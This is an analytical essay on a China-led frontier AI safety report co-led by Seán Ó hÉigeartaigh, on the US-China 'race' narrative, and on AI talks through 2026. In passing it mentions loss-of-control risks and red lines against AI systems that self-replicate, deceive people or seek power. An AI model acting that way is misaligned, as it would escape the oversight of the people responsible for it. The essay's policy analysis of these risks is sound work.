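The most important part of the report for Ó hÉigeartaigh's field is three pages on "major global risks". Zeng and colleagues write that AI may threaten international peace "and even human survival", and that the danger grows as developers approach AGI and possibly superintelligence. Their civilian examples are cross-border failures of energy supply, transport and finance. They also fear that people could lose control of highly autonomous weapons, causing a government to misread an attack and a local conflict to escalate, perhaps to the nuclear level.

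They argue that one badly regulated country could endanger everyone, and call this the "barrel effect", after the Chinese saying that a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Existing safeguards have three gaps, in their view. Only a few countries take part in joint tests of the most dangerous capabilities, controls on the sources of risk are weak, and no international mechanism can quickly stop a dangerous project. They make four proposals in response:

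- Governments should agree to prevent AI from escaping human control, and set requirements for its use in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology.
- All countries should be able to take part in monitoring frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. This would involve joint testing, standard indicators of risk, and regular assessments of what the models can do.
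- International rules should cover critical resources such as computing power, data and open-source algorithms.
- In an emergency, countries should act together to suspend hazardous research, halt deployments, or restrict the flow of money and technology.

The last proposal goes far for an organisation so close to a government, since it could give other countries a say in stopping a national AI project. But the proposals give little detail. This part of the report includes no account of how a civilian AI system might escape control, and it lists no capability that would automatically trigger a pause. The red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety were more specific. The monitoring scheme also leaves open whether outside testers could examine a model before its release, and how they would protect a company's or a state's secrets.

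The proposal on critical resources can be read in two ways. In the main text, its purpose is to reduce misuse at its "source", which suggests limits on who can get powerful chips and algorithms. The appendix presents it partly as a remedy for unequal distribution and monopoly, and cites the World Trade Organization as a model of fair access. A government worried about terrorism and a government short of chips could therefore both support the proposal, the first expecting tighter limits and the second expecting wider access. Stix and Maas warned about this kind of brittle agreement.

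### One risk through the tiers

Zeng and colleagues call their main working method "Scientific Assessment + Tiered Dialogue". The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would help identify and classify risks and give early warning. Who discusses each risk would then depend on how serious it is.

Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids. If it finds only simple, easily fixed flaws, technical experts from different countries would compare test results and share methods in routine meetings. If a later model could break into the control systems of many electricity companies, the risk would be specific to one sector, and the relevant professional and regional organisations would join in. They might agree on how to warn operators before criminals could use the same technique.

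Tests might then show that the model could cause blackouts in several countries at once. A government might mistake such a blackout for a military attack, so the matter would go to national representatives and, if necessary, to heads of government. They could invoke the emergency measures and ask a developer to withdraw the model.

The method's advantage is that most of the work happens among specialists, who can agree on a test result even when their governments agree on little else. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng made a similar argument in 2020. The weak point is the move from one level to the next, because Zeng and colleagues write only that the discussion should rise "as appropriate", without saying who decides. The country where the developer is based would have a strong motive to keep the matter at the technical level.

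### A platform under the United Nations

In the longer term, they want a global platform for AI safety with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. It would build on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinate the work of UN agencies, set standards and have some oversight powers. International conventions would gradually create duties for member states. Countries with leading developers would carry more responsibility for assessing frontier models, and poorer countries would get help with finance, computing power and training. Each country's participation would be assessed regularly, and the effect on its reputation is meant to discourage governments from withdrawing.

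A good argument for choosing the UN is that most of the world has no vote in clubs of advanced countries, and a rule that doesn't cover a country with a capable AI industry leaves a gap. But those clubs can move faster, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that international negotiations take years while AI changes in months or even weeks. Reputational damage is also a weak penalty for a great power that believes its security is at stake.

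They name geopolitical rivalry as one of the four problems, but their answer to it is the least developed part of the plan. They rely largely on a consensus that AI should be "People-Centered" and "for Good", which they think nearly every government shares. They are probably right, but agreeing with such broad phrases doesn't commit a government to let foreigners test its best models.

### What can be attributed to Ó hÉigeartaigh?

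The front pages list Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh as co-leads, then many experts who supplied material or comments, and then a writing group, which does not include Ó hÉigeartaigh. The layout of the names is slightly confusing, but the writing group appears to have 14 members: Zeng and four colleagues from his institutes, two staff of the World Internet Conference, and seven people from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The order of names in the Chinese edition, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues published under the same programme, fits this reading. So does the suggested citation, which lists the other 13 members straight after the two co-leads.

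He shares responsibility for the report as a whole, because he co-led the project, spoke on the draft and presented the result, but this doesn't show that he wrote or agreed with any particular sentence. The distinction matters most for the passages on rivalry, where Zeng and colleagues criticise "export controls, technological blockades, and supply chain decoupling" and the growth of rules made by "small cliques". They don't name the United States, but its controls on advanced chips are the obvious target, and they cite two American analyses of those controls. The final chapter takes its title from the Chinese government's phrase about a "shared future for humankind".

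By comparison, the report mentions Chinese policies only as useful examples. It presents China's rules for labelling AI-generated content as a model for others, and does not discuss censorship or the state's own use of AI for surveillance. In 2020, Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors had named the tracking of Uighur Muslims as a possible cause of mistrust. The difference is a fair indication of what a writer can publish through each channel.

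The passages on human survival are not necessarily Ó hÉigeartaigh's contribution, though the subject is his speciality, because Zeng has similar concerns and the Chinese government had already addressed it. Zeng and colleagues credit earlier Chinese policy documents with "fundamental guidelines for trustworthy AI" to deal with loss of control, and their own first proposal begins with "fundamental principles of trustworthy AI". On this point, influence may run from the regulator to the report at least as much as the other way.

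### What the programme did in 2026

The programme's next subject was frontier AI. More than 50 experts, including people from the OECD, UNESCO, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese AI developer MiniMax, met in Beijing and online on 20 March 2026 to discuss the outline of a new report. Ó hÉigeartaigh again helped to close the meeting. The World Internet Conference said it planned a yearly series on frontier AI.

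The committee held another symposium in Beijing on 15 July, according to JRJ's *前沿AI安全风险协同治理* (2026), an automatically written item on a Chinese financial site. The UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, sent a video address. The finished report, whose title translates as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026: Risk Perception and Coordinated Governance*, came out at the Wuzhen Summit in early November, where Zeng presented it. People's Daily wrote that it surveys the risks, identifies weak points in current governance and recommends closer coordination. The newspaper doesn't mention Ó hÉigeartaigh, so his part in the final text is unclear.

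In an interview at the summit with the state news site Guangming Online, Zeng rejected the idea that countries must trade safety against development, and said research had shown that a model can become much safer with no real loss in its ability to solve problems (Xing, 2026, *乌镇声音*). He also wanted countries to notify each other of serious safety incidents, so that the same accident does not recur in different places. This is one of the more practical ideas in the 2025 report, and it would not require a new UN body.

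The summit's main theme was open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. It produced an initiative on open AI with 18 proposals, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). This is in tension with the programme's concern about frontier risks. Zhao (2026) reported in *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”* that a leader of Alibaba's Qwen models acknowledged at the summit that a developer cannot recall an open model after release, and that others may remove its safeguards. An emergency agreement to halt a deployment would come too late for a model that had already been released this way.

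### Does taking part lend credibility to the state?

A critic could object that the conference gains more from Ó hÉigeartaigh than he does from it. A document that condemns export controls and adopts the government's slogans looks like official advocacy when only Chinese institutions sign it. With a Cambridge professor as co-lead, officials can present the same positions as the findings of international research. The conference's publicity gives some grounds for this worry. According to its account of the launch, which China Daily carried, experts "unanimously acknowledged the integrity and constructiveness" of the report. A foreign contributor who had doubts about one chapter would have no easy way to correct that impression.

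The reply is that outsiders can influence a government only if they take part in its discussions. The 2020 paper described how Chinese researchers lost trust when Western organisers held meetings about China without them, and a Western boycott of Chinese forums would probably have a similar effect. If the Cyberspace Administration is going to write rules for frontier AI anyway, it is better that its officials hear from people who have spent years working on catastrophic risk.

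AI Safety in China offers some support for this. Concordia found that the 2025 report emphasised frontier safety much more than the conference's earlier publications had, and thought the report could shape the regulator's views. But it noted that the official summaries of that year's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. Concordia concluded that experts, not yet political leaders, were driving the discussion of extreme risks.

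Safety was more prominent a year later. Zhao describes speakers at the 2026 opening and main forum repeatedly raising it, including the chairman of the telecoms company ZTE, who said that the faster AI runs, the more it needs a seat belt. Most of these speakers were executives and engineers talking about fraud, data security and open-source models. Xinhua and Tao and Yin report that the premier spoke about openness, sharing technology and respect for other countries' cybersecurity concerns. Neither account includes any mention of losing control of AI.

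The case for taking part therefore rests mainly on influence that the programme may have later, while the conference benefits from foreign names immediately. Ó hÉigeartaigh could reduce this drawback without leaving by adding a signed note to the next report, saying which recommendations he supports and where he disagrees. That would make it harder for anyone to use his name to support the rest. If the conference refused to print the note, that would be evidence of how much independence its foreign partners have.

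## Does rivalry between the US and China leave room for cooperation?

By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI again, though they had jointly published very little about it. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks much more cooperation is possible, because he believes American companies and officials have largely invented the contest that seems to rule it out. Chinese policy documents mostly support his view. But they don't show what China would do if its leaders came to expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and the best arguments for keeping an American lead are about that scenario.

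### From race rhetoric to a "dangerous fiction"

His argument goes back to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which he wrote in November 2017 with Stephen Cave, a colleague at CFI. The paper treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of danger. They were concerned that developers might cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict might grow. Talk of a race alone can contribute to both, since a government that believes it is behind may treat safety rules as a handicap even if its rival isn't trying to win.

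According to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), talk of an AI race reflected "real shifts in strategy", as companies competed for scarce researchers and China announced ambitions for global leadership. The paper shared a best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics, according to CSER's page on it. Thilo Hagendorff drew on the paper in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), but thought that in practice a race had "long since established itself".

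Ó hÉigeartaigh's position in 2019 was close to that. In *AGI*, his slides for a talk on racing and cooperating, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quoted a line from the Chinese government's 2017 plan about building "China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI". He described many competitions, including those over talent, markets and military uses, and noted that competition can drive innovation.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later made a sharper argument in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which he had written by September 2025. It appeared the next year as a chapter in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a book edited by Rangeley and Fairfax that also has a chapter by Zeng. The chapter's central claim, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), is that the idea of the US and China racing for dominance started as a fiction and in important ways still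 is one. He argued that a race needs more than one side, and that the companies really competing to reach AGI first are mostly American.

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the two countries are rivals, but he denies that China is competing for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. He wrote that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). He made a similar case for general readers in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article in the magazine The Wire China.

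"When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 paper he wrote with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, contains the fullest evidence. Liu set out much of it the following month in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 warning about race rhetoric did not require him to decide whether a race existed, but he now makes a factual claim about China that evidence can count against.

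### What do China's plans and spending show?

Liu found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the "AI+" Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, revive the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does include a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which she reads as cautious. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power, which Liu thinks a serious state AGI project would require.

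Other specialists read the policy the same way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal is not to achieve AGI (Chan, 2026), though the hearing was titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The Brookings commentary *China is running multiple AI races* likewise contrasts China's wider range of goals with the American "obsession" with AGI.

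This is good evidence about declared policy, but a government could still keep a military AGI project out of its published plans. Rendall and colleagues allow for this, saying that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". They add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

The evidence on spending is less clear. Liu compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. One pair of companies proves little, but private investment overall is also higher in the US than in China. Private investment figures exclude state money, however, and Amadori and colleagues mention a Chinese announcement of one trillion yuan for AI and robotics.

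A bigger difficulty is that low spending may reflect what Chinese companies can afford or obtain. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Liu that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it wouldn't make sense for them to bet everything on scale. American export controls are one reason for the chip shortage. If the controls ended, the companies might behave differently, so the spending gap is weaker evidence of China's intentions than the policy documents are.

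### Who gains from the race narrative?

Liu traces the narrative through almost a decade of lobbying. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook brought up Chinese competitors in 2018 when senators asked him about privacy. Opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions to the Trump administration for an AI plan, including in a request for looser copyright rules.

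Military suppliers have gained as well. Scale AI, whose chief executive told Congress that China was outspending the United States on military AI, received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote one of the best-known essays on beating China to AGI, started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

Many people therefore have a motive to exaggerate, but they may still be right, and Liu accepts that some believe what they say. The companies also have different interests, and they use the same claim to support opposite policies. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on chips so that the United States stays ahead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

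The critics may have conflicts of interest too, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, like his opponents', has to be judged on its evidence. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded some of the think tanks in her story. Ó hÉigeartaigh has built part of his career on cooperation with China, and the World Internet Conference report he co-led condemned export controls.

### How could the story fulfil itself?

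When American officials assume that China is racing, they loosen rules at home and try to hold China back. Chinese leaders see this and conclude that the United States is seeking dominance. People in Beijing who favour caution then lose the argument, and China starts the race that the Americans had feared.

Evidence for the middle of this chain is thin. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". She told Liu that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards. This is only one remark, though it comes from someone in a position to know. Rendall and colleagues also think China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, but they present this as a risk, since China has not visibly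 done so.

### The case for keeping a lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for political reform, backed by the threat of superior military power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman and Amodei both think a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states.

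The argument for keeping a lead over China is serious. If AGI brings lasting power, an authoritarian victory might be impossible to reverse, and a democratic government could reasonably go to great lengths to avoid even a small chance of it. China's current plans are only partly reassuring, because they can change within a year and a lost lead might take far longer to recover.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to take AGI seriously, so his argument doesn't require that it already does. He also argued that a healthy lead would make AI safer. The leading country could give up part of its lead by slowing down at the most dangerous stage to work on safety, and could negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about present Chinese policy doesn't bear on either claim. It does undermine a different claim, common in Washington,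 that the race is already under way.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic. It argues that the advantage of being first is so great that each side would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first. Fear would then be enough to start a race even if both countries wanted to avoid one. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks a race would be dangerous, but this argument weakens the case for his remedy, because correcting false beliefs about China would not remove the incentive to launch first.

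Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner that China might attack before the United States could use its advantage, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home. They also argue that a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety, in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest. This last objection is the most damaging, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of the race strengthens it. If American companies are mainly racing each other, a company that slows down loses ground to its American rivals, however far behind China may be.

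There is also reason to doubt that a lead would last. An article on the legal site Lawfare points out that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge about AI spreads quickly as rivals copy it. Copying would do little to prevent a lasting lead, though, if one laboratory's systems began to improve themselves faster than anyone could copy them.

### Chinese companies and the dispute over copying

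The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, which complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that only one side is trying to win. Liu replies that these companies spend far less than American ones, and that Chinese scientists have more varied ideas about how to build AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, thinks true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. But a company that spends less or takes a different approach is still trying to build AGI.

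Some of the disagreement comes from comparing the Chinese state with American companies. Both countries have companies that want AGI, and the American ones have much more money. The two governments also look more alike than the race narrative suggests. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the Chinese government has not committed itself to a race to AGI, but for much of this period the American government had not consistently done so either.

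The dispute over distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) further complicates his case. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

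If Chinese companies can copy part of what Americans pay to discover, their low spending is an even poorer measure of their ambition. We can infer little about the Chinese government's aims from the dispute, since a company may copy a model just to sell a cheaper product. The dispute also weakens the case for racing, because a lead is a poor basis for lasting dominance if rivals can copy the technology behind it for a fraction of the cost. The clearest effect is on trust, since American officials who think China is stealing their technology will want to share less, including about safety.

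### What could the two sides safely discuss?

Scientists from both countries have reached agreement through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. The dialogues are closer to Track II in the narrow sense than most of Ó hÉigeartaigh's workshops with Zeng, because senior researchers from both countries meet privately before publishing a statement. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants drew up red lines against AI systems that replicate autonomously, deceive people, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks.

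Later statements focused more on enforcing such limits. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to pay for research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that others could check. This shift was sensible because regulators cannot enforce a rule against deceiving them unless they can detect the deception.

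Two studies from 2025 took a more systematic approach to choosing topics. Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in the original languages, coding the risks they covered and the governance methods they proposed. They found considerable overlap on algorithmic transparency, system reliability and the need to involve many groups in governance. This method is a good way to draft a first agenda because it identifies where officials and companies already use similar language. They may not mean the same thing by it, though, and the earlier comparison of Chinese and European ideas of fairness is a reason for caution.

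Bucknall and colleagues instead asked what could go wrong if the two sides did work together. They considered whether a joint project might strengthen capabilities, expose secrets or give one side a chance to harm the other. They rated shared safety protocols and verification favourably. Their study is the more useful of the two to a nervous government because it takes the rivalry as given. Verification is an especially good subject for cooperation because it would help even if Amodei were right about China, and it would make any later agreement easier to trust.

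Rendall and colleagues give another reason for joint safety research. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, so each country has an interest in its rival knowing how to control it. This holds even in a race, although a race would also make both governments more secretive.

### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow and included no means of checking compliance, but both governments published it in their accounts of the meeting.

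Contacts resumed under President Trump in May 2026, when the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue. In September, after another summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be valuable if an AI system caused a blackout or a cyberattack and each government had to decide quickly whether the other was responsible.

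Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without specifying them, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The 2024 nuclear commitment is therefore still firmer than the broader military one, though the broader one would matter more often.

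These events are a partial test of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race narrative obstructs cooperation. In the spring of 2026, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. In a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, he said that China was "trailing substantially" and that he wanted to keep the lead. Yet reports in May 2026 named him as the likely leader of the American side in the talks. Belief in a race evidently doesn't stop officials from talking, but it may limit what they are willing to sign, which would fit the lack of detail so far.

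China's public language on AI risk grew stronger in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

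The essay is encouraging for Ó hÉigeartaigh. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" he worried that some leaders took superintelligence seriously while others thought it a fantasy, and he asked whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if governments had disagreed greatly about how destructive the bomb was. But the essay also fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the party would come to take superintelligence seriously. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has more reason to cooperate on preventing one, but also more reason to want control of the first one. Which motive proves stronger in Beijing may depend partly on what Washington offers.

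### Did unofficial talks make a difference?

No public evidence shows that Track II work caused any of these official steps, though two of them followed Track II discussions of similar subjects. The Venice scientists had asked governments to prepare for emergencies two years before the incident channel, and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been discussing AI and security for five years when Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement. Influence is more plausible in the nuclear case, because the dialogue involved people with access to both governments. But officials have their own reasons to fear an accidental war, and crisis hotlines are much older than these dialogues. A negotiator's account of where a proposal came from, or an official draft that borrowed distinctive wording from a private meeting, would be better evidence.

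Researchers at Carnegie have suggested a more modest approach, in which the two countries pursue AI safety "in parallel". Each government would make its own companies' systems safer for its own reasons, and the two would exchange useful lessons without first negotiating a treaty. This requires much less trust than the UN platform Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme proposed, and it can go ahead while the two sides still argue about chips and distillation. Scientists could help by comparing test methods, which is the kind of contact Ó hÉigeartaigh has spent years building.

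Its weakness is that it relies on each government wanting safety enough to accept some delay. If either comes to think that a few months' lead could decide everything, it will be tempted to drop its own rules, and learning from the other side won't prevent that. At that point the two governments would need limits that each could verify the other was following, so research on verification would have to start well before then.
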